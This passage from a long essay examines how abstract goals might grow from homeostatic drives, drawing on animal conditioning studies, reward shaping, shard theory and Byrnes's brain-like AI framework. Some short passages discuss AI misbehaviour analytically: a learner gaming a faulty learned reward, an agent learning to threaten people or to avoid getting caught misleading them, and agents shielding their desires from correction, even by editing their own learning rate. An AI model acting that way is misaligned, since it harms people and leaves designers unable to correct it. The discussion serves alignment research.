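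This follows from the drive values in the simulation, which were about 3.0 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy. Going from low to high therefore gave a reward of 2.9. A possessor with high energy that passes the food has a 10 per cent risk of dropping to low, an expected loss of about 0.3. Without coupling it gets nothing in return, but with coupling, feeding a hungry partner gives it half of 2.9, or about 1.5. On this one-step calculation, helping gives a net gain whenever the weight on the partner's drive is above 0.1.

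The result also held in a corridor where the possessor had to carry food from one end to the other, and on an open field where both agents could move. On the field, an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other fed it. In one recorded sequence, an agent fetched food for its immobilised partner and got it moving again.

In a further experiment, the possessor could not read its partner's energy directly. It saw only an expression, five numbers produced by the partner's internal state. Both agents produced expressions in the same way, so the possessor could estimate its partner's energy by learning how its own expressions related to its own energy. In the corridor, pairs lasted about 350 steps on average when the possessor made this estimate without coupling, 2,147 with coupling alone, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both. Coupled possessors that had never learned to read expressions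 still kept pairs going for 1,100 to 1,600 steps, with wide variation, which Yoshida and Man say needs more study.

In these experiments, an agent's concern for its own energy did not grow into concern for another's, even when it could see the other's need. Yoshida and Man had to add that concern to the drive. Once they had, the agents learned when to fetch food and when to hand it over. The added goal was also concrete, since it concerned a second agent's energy level. The version with expressions comes a little closer to an abstract goal, because the possessor's reward depended on something it had to learn to recognise. But the researchers chose what that was and made the reward depend on it.

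### Ends that stay at the set points

This research supports the most modest of the three claims about abstract goals and drives, that behaviour can become complex while the ends stay the same. The agents forage, rest, prepare for cold and feed each other, all to keep a few quantities near their targets.

The formula for G shows why an agent's goals do not change. If nothing disturbs its body, the most an agent can earn from any starting point is D₀, the drive it starts with. At its set points D₀ is zero, so it has nothing left to gain. Some researchers hope this property will make AI systems safer. The office robot, like any agent that strictly follows the textbook design, should fail the permanent-battery test because it has nothing to gain from its map.

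Keramati and Gutkin say their theory explains how money, or a light that signals food, acquires motivational value. Each gains value by predicting a later reward, as the corridor leading to a dock did. The light is therefore a means to food, however strongly the animal responds to it. They also accept that the theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity, and call extending it to social rewards and novelty a key challenge.

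One response is to look for more regulated quantities. Yoshida and colleagues point to recent evidence that the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps to control hunger and temperature, regulates social contact similarly. If so, people would have an inborn set point for social contact too. They also cite a proposal by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield that people set themselves financial targets, which then work as set points. This is more relevant to abstract goals, because nobody is born with a target for savings. Homeostatic theory can describe how a person behaves once she has the target, but not how she came to have it or why missing it should matter to her. For a goal like fairness, it isn't clear what quantity would be regulated. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to specify training functions for complex goals, partly because so little is known about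 the structure of abstract needs.

Work on artificial agents is in much the same position. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews ideas for machines that monitor and regulate their own internal condition, and observes that designers still impose the objectives of current systems from outside. In his own proposal, each internal variable has a preferred range, and the agent's reward is

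r = r(task) − λ × (cost of leaving the preferred ranges)

where λ sets how much the body counts against the task. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal instability. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that. If λ is 1 and the cost is 19, a task worth 20 is still worth doing, so the penalty has to rise steeply enough to outweigh any task the agent might meet.

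Candia-Rivera also says that such a machine should be able to estimate its own internal state, keep that state within bounds, adjust its behaviour to its uncertainty, and change its subgoals when its internal state deviates. The last ability changes only subgoals, though it sounds the most like an agent forming its own goals. When a robot stops mapping to look for a dock, its task reward and preferred ranges are still the ones its designer chose.

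## How a means becomes an end, and whether it stays one

An agent that only regulates its body should give up a means that no longer helps, but people often seem to keep using it. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, thought that one could trace every adult purpose back to infancy, but that the connection was only historical, like that between a full-grown tree and its seed.

His former sailor is now a wealthy banker and longs for the sea more than ever. A good workman does careful work even when his security doesn't depend on it and quicker, sloppier work would pay better. A businessman who became rich long ago works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry out his plans. A mother at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the law and the neighbours. She then comes to love him, and stands by him even when he turns out to be a criminal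 who lives off her.

These stories resemble the permanent-battery test because the behaviour continues after the original benefit has gone. But Allport could not check what kept the behaviour going. The workman may be protecting his opinion of himself, and the mother may have an inborn tendency to bond with a child she cares for. The stories are fairly good evidence that the first motive no longer drives the behaviour, but they don't rule out another inborn motive.

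The animal evidence had a similar weakness. Allport cited rats that learned a habit while hungry and often performed it after eating their fill, and rats that kept taking a long path after learning a shorter one. The well-fed rats may not yet have learned that food is worth little on a full stomach. Both groups may also have acted from habit, in which a situation triggers a movement whatever its result. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing a lever after illness had put them off the food it used to deliver, yet they visited the food tray less. They no longer wanted the food, so they were pressing out of habit, not because pressing had become an end.

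The psychologist William McDougall raised a different objection, that if habits turn into motives, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives, but hardly anyone walks across a room because they are good at walking. Allport accepted this and narrowed his claim to skills that a person is still perfecting. A learner driver wants to master driving, but once it is automatic, driving becomes a way of getting somewhere. Science and art can hold a person's interest for life because nobody fully masters them. On this view, the office robot might go on mapping a building whose walls keep moving, but it would lose interest in one it had mapped completely.

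Allport also conceded that most conditioned reflexes die out. A dog stops salivating at a bell unless food follows at least sometimes. He thought human life contained many exceptions, such as a single accident that leaves a lifelong phobia. He thought this happened because an emotional shock tends to become compulsive if it has time to set, so he approved of the advice to drive again immediately after a crash.

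### Working for a cue after the food has lost its value

Later experimenters found a way to rule out habit. They show a rat a visual cue, such as a light, and follow it with food. Then they give the rat a lever it has never used, which turns on the light but delivers no food. *The amygdala* explains that a second lever does nothing, so extra presses on the first must be for the light. Rats do learn to press for it. This effect is called conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral stimulus paired with a reward itself comes to reward behaviour.

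The rats might still be hoping for food, in which case the light is only a means. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, tested this by devaluing the food. As Rigoli describes the experiment, the rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. They then received the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick. If they had wanted the cue only for the sugar, they should not have pressed for it, but they did. K. A. Burke and colleagues supported the result in 2008.

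This is the best evidence that a means can become an end, because the lever was new and the food had lost its appeal. Burke's team also found signs that the brain stores a cue's two kinds of value separately. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, had trouble using a cue as a means to food but still valued the cue itself. Rigoli infers that another region must store that value, and says nobody has yet established which.

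It is less clear how general the result is. With ordinary lever pressing for food, devaluation has less effect after long training than after short training. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces data from animals that had earned either 120 or 360 rewards before the devaluation, which had less effect on the first unrewarded presses of the 360-reward group. Conditioned reinforcement may follow the same pattern, but Rigoli found no experiment that had varied the length of training to test this. Researchers have also shown that animals prefer options that produce a signal of safety from electric shock, but did not test whether the animals want the signal for its own sake.

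Rigoli suggests that evolution let animals value a cue such as a light for itself because this saves planning. A hunter cannot work through every possible hunt, just as a chess player cannot work through every line to the end of the game. If a cue nearly always leads to food, an animal can seek the cue and skip the calculation. An ordinary subgoal also saves planning, but the agent drops it once it sees that the subgoal no longer serves the larger aim. An acquired incentive continues to motivate the agent for longer, which makes it quicker to use but more likely to mislead.

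### A cue two steps from food

A cue that has never appeared with food can also gain value. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light comes before food. It then learns that a tone comes before the light, with no food given, and starts to respond to the tone as well. Robert Rescorla (1980) described animals that stopped responding to the light after the experimenter devalued the food, but went on responding to the tone. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* credits the same finding to Rescorla's earlier work with Peter Holland.

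The order of events helps explain this odd result. Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, review evidence that the tone becomes linked to the motivational state that food produces, rather than to the food itself or the light. When the animal hears the tone, it feels something of that state without expecting a particular meal, so spoiling the meal makes no difference. Similarly, rats that learned to fear a light paired with shock, and then a tone paired with the light, still feared the tone after the experimenters extinguished their fear of the light.

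The tone's independence depends on how the experimenter arranges the cues:

| Arrangement | What happens to the response to the second cue |
|---|---|
| Light and food first, then tone followed by light | It survives devaluing the food or extinguishing the light |
| The same, but tone and light come on together | It falls when the light is extinguished |
| The same, but both cues are lights or both are sounds | It can fall when the first cue is extinguished |
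| Tone and light first, then light and food | It falls when the food is devalued |

The last row is called sensory preconditioning. The animal learns that the tone goes with the light before either has any value, so it has to work out later that the tone might mean food. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive*, rats that had learned to avoid the food after becoming sick from it responded less to such a cue on its first presentations than rats that had not. It therefore seems that a cue can become a new end only if it occurs while the thing it leads to already has value, and that knowing the one leads to the other is not enough.

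Rigoli concludes that the light is partly a means and partly an end, because Parkinson's rats worked for such a cue after devaluation while Rescorla's animals stopped reacting to it. He regards the tone as only an end. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since an animal can react to a tone without wanting to hear it. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats pressed a lever for a second-order cue after only 12 pairings with the first cue, but that test did not devalue the food. Rigoli notes that nobody has done the missing experiment, which would devalue the food and then offer the rats a new lever that produces the tone.

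If rats pressed that lever, value could pass along a chain of pairings until the last link no longer depended on any primal drive. But longer training may weaken the chain. According to Gostolupce and colleagues, animals respond less to the second cue the more often it is paired with the first. In one study of learned fear in rats, the second cue came to signal, after 100 pairings, that the feared event would not come.

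### Why a learned value should fade

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning from 1972, predicts that an acquired incentive will disappear without support. If V is the value of a cue, R the reward that follows it and α the learning rate, each trial changes the value by

V ← V + α(R − V)

With a learning rate of 0.3 and a reward of 10, the first pairing raises the cue's value from 0 to 3. The second closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap to 10, which raises the value to 5.1. After five pairings the value is 8.3. Then the rewards stop, so R is zero and each trial removes 30 per cent of the remaining value. After five unrewarded trials the value is 1.4.

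| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, followed by food | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Light, after the food stops | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Tone, followed by the light without food | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The last row needs a different rule because Rescorla–Wagner updates values only from the reward that arrives, so it would leave the tone at zero, as *SSCC TD* points out. Temporal-difference learning, which gave the robot's corridor its value, uses the change from one prediction to the next, so the tone can gain value from the light. With the same learning rate and a discount rate of 0.9, the tone's value rises for three trials and then falls because the light is losing value. A simple learner's values should therefore fade even at the second step, though real animals may also learn that the tone signals the absence of food.

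The rule changes a cue's value only when the cue appears. If a light is off while a rat is made sick from sugar water, the light is still worth 8.3 when the rat first meets the lever. This would explain Parkinson's result, but it also predicts that the rats will eventually stop pressing. Rigoli reports that acquired incentives do generally lose their influence on behaviour after an animal has met them repeatedly without an inborn reward. The devaluation test can show that an animal values a cue apart from its food, but finding out whether that lasts requires longer testing.

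Extinction may suppress a value without erasing it. A conditioned response that has died out in one experimental chamber often returns when the animal meets the cue in a different one, or after some time has passed. If acquired incentives behave the same way, a robot might stop mapping one building and start again in the next. Rigoli calls this an open question, because the experiments concern responses such as salivation and fear, not what animals will work for. He also notes that people mostly form their ethical values by the end of adolescence and keep them. But adults usually live among people who share and reward those values, so this is weak evidence that the values would last without that support.

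### Paying an agent for its means

The textbook learner's values fade in the same way, because under standard conditions they converge on the reward it can actually expect. One might try to prevent this by rewarding the agent for its means. Whether that creates a new end depends on how the added reward works.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the main result in 1999. They studied shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up learning. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

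F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the doorway has a potential of 10, the corridor has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Stepping into the doorway gives the robot an extra reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Stepping back out gives it −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so going in and out adds nothing to its total reward. If the designer had instead given the robot 9 for every entry and no penalty for leaving, it could have collected reward forever by walking in and out of the doorway.

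The same cancellation happens on any route, because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potentials stay within bounds, the extra rewards over an endless run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best. Ng and his colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

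So rewarding an agent for its means can help it learn faster without giving it a new end. Mapping becomes an end for the robot only if it keeps some of the reward it gets for mapping, but then it could also let its battery run down in order to map.

The homeostatic reward differs only slightly from a shaping reward. When the drive changes from D to D′, the agent receives D − D′. If it received D − γD′ instead, the reward would be a shaping reward with a potential of −D, and its discounted total would be D₀ whatever the agent did. A robot with no other reward would then have no reason to recharge.

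### Money and other people's goals

Some learned motives may last because they keep leading to reward. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that a stimulus paired with several inborn rewards becomes more valuable than a stimulus paired with one. Psychologists call such stimuli, which include money, praise and good marks at school, generalised reinforcers. Rigoli finds at best modest experimental support for the idea. He has proposed instead that a stimulus's value depends on the number of contexts in which it predicts reward, so somebody who can spend money in several towns would value it more than somebody who can spend it in only one market. That idea also lacks a systematic test.

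It is hard to show that money has become an end, because we can't easily devalue everything it buys. A person who has just eaten may want money for heating, and a millionaire may want more in case of disaster. Allport's miser is a better example because he keeps adding to a hoard he has no use for, though he may still fear becoming poor again. Similarly, if the office robot's map leads to cool rooms as well as docks, the robot may still value the map as a means even when it doesn't need a dock.

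People also seem to pick up ends from one another. In what Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning, a person works out what somebody else wants and comes to want it too, without any reward being paired with it. Much imitation has a simpler explanation, since a child may copy a movement automatically or take up a friend's game to be with the friend. In one experiment, adults made choices for another person, who gave them feedback, and their own later choices shifted towards that person's preferences. But the feedback may have worked as a reward, in which case this was ordinary conditioning.

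The best evidence comes from a 2008 study of three-to-five-year-olds by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek. The children first did a task in which they earned a plastic disc for each correct answer, and the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children did to get them. When they did another task for discs, their performance improved. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end, since the children had never seen them lead to anything else. But the children may have supposed that the discs were good for something because others were collecting them, or may have wanted discs to belong to the group.

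The office robot could acquire an interest in maps by imitating a surveyor it worked beside. But imitation requires somebody who already has the goal, so it explains how ends spread better than how they first arise.

### Keeping a reward after its source has gone

Children usually keep some of their parents' standards when their parents are out of the room. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates how this might work. A learner moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. While a simulated caregiver was present, reaching the green square earned a social reward of 0.4, about nine times that penalty.

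The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square, because moving was now penalized and brought no benefit. Its performance fell to zero, as in the permanent-battery test.

A second learner had an extra neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the learner's situation and action. When the caregiver left, the network's predictions replaced the missing reward. In symbols, the learner's total reward was

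U = R(environment) + P × R(social) + (1 − P) × R(internal)

where P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn new things alone. After training with one obstacle, it practised on grids with five, using only its internal reward, and did about as well as a learner that still received the real one. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also report success with a prosocial version, in which the caregiver rewarded the learner when another player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, so the learner had to move it to earn the reward.

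The result was quite different when the internal network was trained on a twelfth of the data. The learner's internal reward went up after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the green square less often. It had found loops of movement that the network wrongly scored as good. This is a form of specification gaming, except that the learner had acquired the faulty reward function for itself.

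The green square became an end in a meaningful sense, because the learner pursued it when no approval could follow. But the design has two limits as an account of how new goals grow from survival drives. First, the learner valued social reward from the start, and the caregiver chose what to reward. Second, the network preserves interest only in things that earned reward directly. If the office robot had such a network for its charging reward and then received a permanent battery, it would keep seeking docks, but it would still map only to find them.

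The internal reward, and with it the new end, lasts because the network learns only from the caregiver's feedback and so stops learning when the caregiver leaves. If it had also learned from the later episodes, in which the green square brought no social reward, its predictions would have fallen towards zero, as the light's value did.

### The dilemma of when to stop learning

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) examines what happens when an agent stops revising its desires. He considers a future AI with broad, human-like abilities that learns in roughly the way he thinks the brain does, through two processes. One learns facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other revises desires in light of reward, as when somebody tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. By "desires" he means something close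 to the value function described earlier.

If the second process never stops, the agent's desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, if the reward function counts human approval, an agent that keeps learning may discover that threatening people's families makes them approve, and come to want to do that. The same process would remove the office robot's interest in maps, so continued learning tends to remove new ends, whether or not people would want the agent to have them.

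Stopping the process lets a new end survive, but what survives depends on the agent's history. Two identical robots, for example, might work in different buildings. In the first, mapping is the quickest way to find a dock. In the second, the cleaners unplug their machines at the docks every evening, so the quickest way is to follow a cleaner. If both robots stop revising their desires after a month, one may go on valuing maps and the other the company of cleaners, though they started with the same two drives. What survives also depends on when the process stops. In the earlier example, a cue frozen after one pairing would keep a value of 3, while one frozen after five would keep 8.3.

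Byrnes calls this path-dependence and considers it the minor danger of stopping too soon, or under-sculpting. He worries more about what happens when the agent's concepts change. Suppose the robot has a frozen desire to know the building, and the company then opens an annexe across the road. Nothing in the frozen desire settles whether the annexe counts. A person with a similar doubt about, say, what counts as helping somebody can imagine the case and notice how she feels about it, because her inborn social reactions still work. An agent that has stopped learning from reward may have nothing comparable to consult. (How an end comes to be about a concept in the first place is a further problem.)

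Byrnes doubts that there is a right moment to stop the agent's learning, after it has learned the intended goal but before it has learned to exploit the mistakes. An agent punished for misleading people could learn not to mislead them or not to get caught. He expects it to learn not to get caught first, since people get annoyed when they catch it. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire, so he looks at cases where learning stops only for some desires or in some situations.

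In one of these cases, the agent protects its own desires. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. A reinforcement learner can't learn from a reward it never receives, so an agent that understands its own learning can keep a desire by avoiding whatever would change it. If the office robot wanted to go on mapping, it might avoid resting on a dock with a full battery, in case it came to prefer resting. A more capable agent might edit its own learning rate instead.

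Byrnes expects agents with long-term aims to protect their current desires from change by default. Someone in a long campaign for nuclear disarmament, for example, would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. But Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want and see them as growing wiser. Self-protection can help the designer by keeping the agent's initial desires from being corrupted if they are good, but it can also prevent the designer from correcting bad ones.

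Some desires and fears resist change without any such foresight. Byrnes suggests that thinking of a spider can set off a bodily alarm, which the brain then treats as confirmation that spiders are alarming. Even encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not correct the fear. This is another possible explanation of the lifelong phobias that Allport described. If Byrnes is right, the alarm seems to confirm the fear each time, so the fear never goes through the unrewarded trials that would extinguish it.

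His most interesting case is compassion. Most people would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens in return for a cup of tea, even if nobody would ever find out and the aliens were too far away to affect them. An ordinary reinforcement learner that repeatedly gained from harming distant strangers would learn to do it. Byrnes proposes that people learn compassion from encounters in which another person is physically present, which the brain detects from faces, voices and touch. When nobody is there, the learning rate for this part of the brain drops to zero, but what it has learned still operates. The thought of somebody suffering far away therefore still hurts, and profiting from that suffering doesn't teach us to stop minding. (The inborn part of this story belongs to a wider theory of how the brain steers learning.)

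This would solve the problem that the ordinary learner couldn't when its caregiver left, in a similar way to Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's network. But it is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes describes his own version as oversimplified. One reader replied that much of morality comes from culture and argument. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century felt the impartial concern for strangers that some utilitarians feel today, and the reader thinks these utilitarians acquired the feeling by living with the idea for long enough. If so, desires about other people can also change while a person reads and reasons alone.

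## What inborn circuitry can specify and what must be learned

Byrnes's account of compassion relies on something inborn, as do most of the other accounts of human values described so far. Genes clearly help build eyes, reflexes and feelings such as hunger. It is less clear how they could build a fear of death or a concern for fairness, because a baby has to learn the concepts of death and fairness.

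### Why genes may be unable to target a concept

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner compared this to an engineering problem. Suppose we want to train an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably contain a concept of a tree, so we might plan to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. But we would have to write that reward before training, when nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

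Turner's argument about people has four steps:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, probably starts in a largely random state and learns its concepts from experience.
2. The neurons that come to represent a concept such as death are therefore in no predictable place.
3. Genes lay down inborn circuits before the person has learned anything, so they cannot build a circuit that responds exactly when the person thinks about death.
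4. No inborn circuit can therefore attach fear directly to the idea of death. The same would go for attaching reward to the idea of fairness.

The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye, by contrast, are in much the same place in everybody, so genes could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces and make the detector's output rewarding. Similarly, the designers of the office robot can link its reward to the battery's voltmeter because they know which wire carries its reading, but they can't link the reward to a concept of the building that the robot hasn't formed yet.

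Turner accepts that genes shape the whole adult brain indirectly, but he concludes that the inborn machinery must be fairly simple and that learning has to produce most of what people value. He has become less certain of this since 2022, when he put the chance that genes have access to several of the more interesting mental events at 4 per cent, then 8, then 3. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent.

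### Objections to each step

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, disputed the claim that the cortex starts out random. He cited brain-imaging studies that find genetic influence throughout the brain. In one of them, genes shaped the connections among 39 regions of the cortex more than a shared family environment did. Byrnes replied that the cortex's large-scale wiring can be mostly or entirely inborn while the patterns stored in each region are learned. Similarly, engineers choose which layers of an image-recognition network connect to each other, but set the strengths of those connections randomly before training. Miller's evidence would refute Turner's starting point only if the inherited wiring determined which concepts a person has.

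The claim that concepts form in unpredictable places is weaker. Most people may well have their concept of death in the same small area of the brain. Byrnes accepts that the match could be as close as a millimetre, but doubts that it extends to individual neurons. Turner's own counterexample is people who have been blind from birth, whose brains divide up their functions very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person, blind people should lack that care. Gradient routing, a training method that confines some of what a network learns to chosen parts of it, later moved him to 30 per cent. Something similar in a growing brain could make the rough location of a concept predictable, though he says it is unclear whether genes do this.

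Miller's most direct objection was that selection doesn't need to locate anything. A genetic variant builds a slightly different brain, and if its carriers have more surviving children, the variant spreads. He argued that by Turner's reasoning, a spine or a retina could not evolve either. Miller is right about selection, but this doesn't refute Turner's conclusion. Suppose some variants make people react more strongly to pain, to heights and to the sight of a corpse. If these people live longer and have more surviving children, the variants will spread and nearly everyone will grow up to fear death, but the fear will still have to be built through learning, because no circuit picks out the concept of death. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner, gave Miller a similar answer, saying that he and Turner meant a limit on how built-in circuits can interact with learned concepts.

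A reader of Turner's essay suggested a way around that limit. Animals had circuits for fear and fighting long before they had a cortex, and evolution could have connected the newer areas to the older ones through signals from the body. If the cortex learns partly by predicting those signals, its concepts will be linked to the old circuits. For example, picturing a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner asked for evidence that this extends to abstract concepts. The reader's example doesn't provide it, since an armed man is something one can see.

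### What heritability shows

Miller's main evidence came from twin and adoption studies, which estimate heritability, the share of the differences among people in a population that comes from genetic differences. In a 2015 analysis that combined studies of more than 14 million pairs of twins, average heritability was 0.49 across 17,804 traits. Political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too, and growing up in the same family often makes little difference to them. Miller thought this contradicted the idea that people inherit a few simple rewards and learn the rest.

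Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait across a population is due to genetic differences, so it doesn't show how the trait develops. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people who have fewer lost one in an accident or to disease. The number of feet is therefore hardly heritable, even though genes guide how feet develop.

A trait can also be highly heritable even though nothing inborn specifies it. Suppose a factory builds a hundred office robots, and some are more sensitive to heat. Those robots will spend more time in the cool north wing and map it better. Differences in how well the robots know the north wing would then come largely from how the factory built them, even though nothing in their design specifies a north wing.

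Miller added that if learning took over from genes after birth, heritability should fall with age, but it often increases. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Byrnes found this unsurprising, because people take time to find the way of living that best suits their inborn rewards. A sheltered child whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas attractive can't adopt them until she hears them. Similarly, the heat-sensitive robots would look like the others until they had found the north wing. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in people's values. High heritability rules out the view that everyone starts with identical rewards, but neither his argument nor Turner's depends on that view.

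### Shard theory

Pope and Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how values could form if genes supply only simple rewards. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that is active only in certain contexts.

David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes how a baby might learn to seek lollipops. The baby happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue, and the sugar triggers an inborn reward. The circuit that delivers the reward has no information about which thoughts or movements led to the lollipop, so it might just strengthen everything the brain did in the last 30 seconds but not shortly before that. That would include reaching for a bright red disc, and perhaps also a twitch of the foot. Reaching for red discs leads to more lollipops and so grows stronger, while the twitch never builds up because it is as likely to come before something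 unpleasant as before a reward. If loud crying brings a lollipop within sight, the crying and the reaching join into a longer routine.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses the example of friendship. A man sees his friend smile, and the smile triggers a reward. His brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet her or tell a joke. The inborn part only has to respond to smiles. Over many evenings, thoughts that regularly come before her smiles, such as what she finds funny or when she is free, grow stronger, while thoughts about the café's wallpaper do not. In time, this learned group of thoughts, called a shard, has no effect while he fills in his tax return, but a message from her is enough to activate it and make him more likely to go and see her.

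Genes didn't have to specify which concept was that of a friend, because the reward strengthened whatever concepts were active at the time. Those included both the friend and the smile, so the process so far doesn't determine which of them he values.

Because shards depend on context, the theory could explain some ordinary inconsistencies. A man may avoid bars for weeks and then drink heavily when somebody puts a glass in front of him, because seeing it activates a dormant shard. Udell also thinks that shards can restrain one another once a person can foresee how experience will change him. Someone who dislikes his own selfish streak may turn down a prestigious law school because he expects success there to strengthen it. Most people avoid heroin, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes, because they foresee how it would change them.

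Udell admits that shard theory has gaps, and he doubted from the start that it would work out. Older people are often better at judging which of their past actions caused a bad result, sometimes years afterwards, but an inborn circuit that crudely strengthens recent activity should be no better at this in old age than in infancy. One defender conceded that the theory is incomplete without a description of the settings that genes can vary to make people behave differently. Miller replied that it would have to explain why some people become addicts, climb cliffs without ropes or have six children while others don't. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, found that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less tied to the situations in which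 people learned them.

### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes agrees that people learn their concepts, but he thinks that much more of the reward is inborn. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AI last revised in January 2026, he separates the parts of the brain that learn from scratch from those that don't. The first group, the Learning Subsystem, takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Its output is useless early in life and gradually improves with experience. The second group, the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and it contains specific inborn instructions. For example, it produces goosebumps when the body is cold, and when the body is short of food, it produces hunger and starts to reward the cortex for finding something to eat.

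These rewards explain why similar learning systems produce different behavior in different species. In a simplified example from Byrnes, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards high social status, so each cortex learns what its species needs.

Each subsystem also processes sensory input in its own way. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, which often means a bird is diving at it. The visual cortex might learn to recognise that shape, but genes couldn't connect the escape reaction to neurons whose roles depend on what the mouse later learns. The brainstem therefore has its own, cruder detector. This explanation of why brains seem to do the same job twice applies Turner's argument again.

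Byrnes supports the division partly by comparing species. A region that mostly overlaps with the learning parts of the cortex and striatum makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. This is good evidence that flexible behaviour requires a large learning system, though it doesn't show that the system starts out empty.

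Byrnes holds that every motive ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem, including the desire to understand the universe. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in a similar way, but sees people as intelligent minds in the cortex, trapped with an "old brain" that could ruin their plans for a better future. Byrnes points out that this contradicts Hawkins's own claim that the cortex has no goals, since a system without goals would not make such plans. To illustrate his own view, Byrnes imagines someone telling you that you really ought to put pebbles in your ears. You would keep asking why until an answer reached something you already found attractive or unpleasant. If no answer did, you would have no reason to do it.

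Byrnes calls the inborn sources of reward "innate drives" and thinks people have dozens of them. Hunger and pain are primal drives as defined earlier, but his list also includes curiosity, play and several social drives, which do not keep a simple bodily quantity within bounds.

### How an idea comes to trigger an inborn reaction

If the Steering Subsystem has no access to concepts, it is puzzling that someone can feel a jolt of fear on hearing that there is a spider behind him. Byrnes explains this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) with a "short-term predictor", a small learning circuit that receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and learns to predict an inborn reaction, such as the alarm the brainstem produces at the sight of a scuttling shape.

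A simplified version shows how such a circuit can find a concept in the cortex without its location being specified in advance. Suppose the predictor receives two unlabeled signals from the cortex, one active when the person thinks of a spider and the other when he hears a certain song. Each signal has a weight that starts at zero, and the prediction is the sum of the active signals' weights. After each event, the circuit adds half of the prediction error to the weight of each active signal. The error is the actual alarm (1 or 0) minus the predicted one.

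| Event | Alarm | Weight of spider signal | Weight of song signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider appears while the song plays | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Song alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spider alone | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Song alone | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Spider alone | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

After five events the predictor responds strongly to the thought of a spider and hardly at all to the song. Genes only had to supply the incoming connections and a copy of the alarm signal. Byrnes adds that seeing a spider grabs the person's attention, which interrupts any daydream and makes him less likely to learn to fear the wrong thing.

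The predictor's output can then set off the alarm by itself, as in the lasting fear of spiders described earlier. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why this matters. A brain that received a penalty only while a spider was in view might at first feel uneasy about a spider it couldn't see, because the two situations are alike. But it would soon learn that unseen spiders bring no penalty, and that closing its eyes makes the penalty stop. If the thought of a spider triggers a real penalty, the brain doesn't learn this, and the person keeps trying to avoid spiders whether he can see them or not.

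Turner's argument rules out an inborn circuit that locates an idea in the cortex, but it allows a learned connection from the idea to an inborn circuit. Byrnes's theory relies on such connections.

### Sympathy and approval

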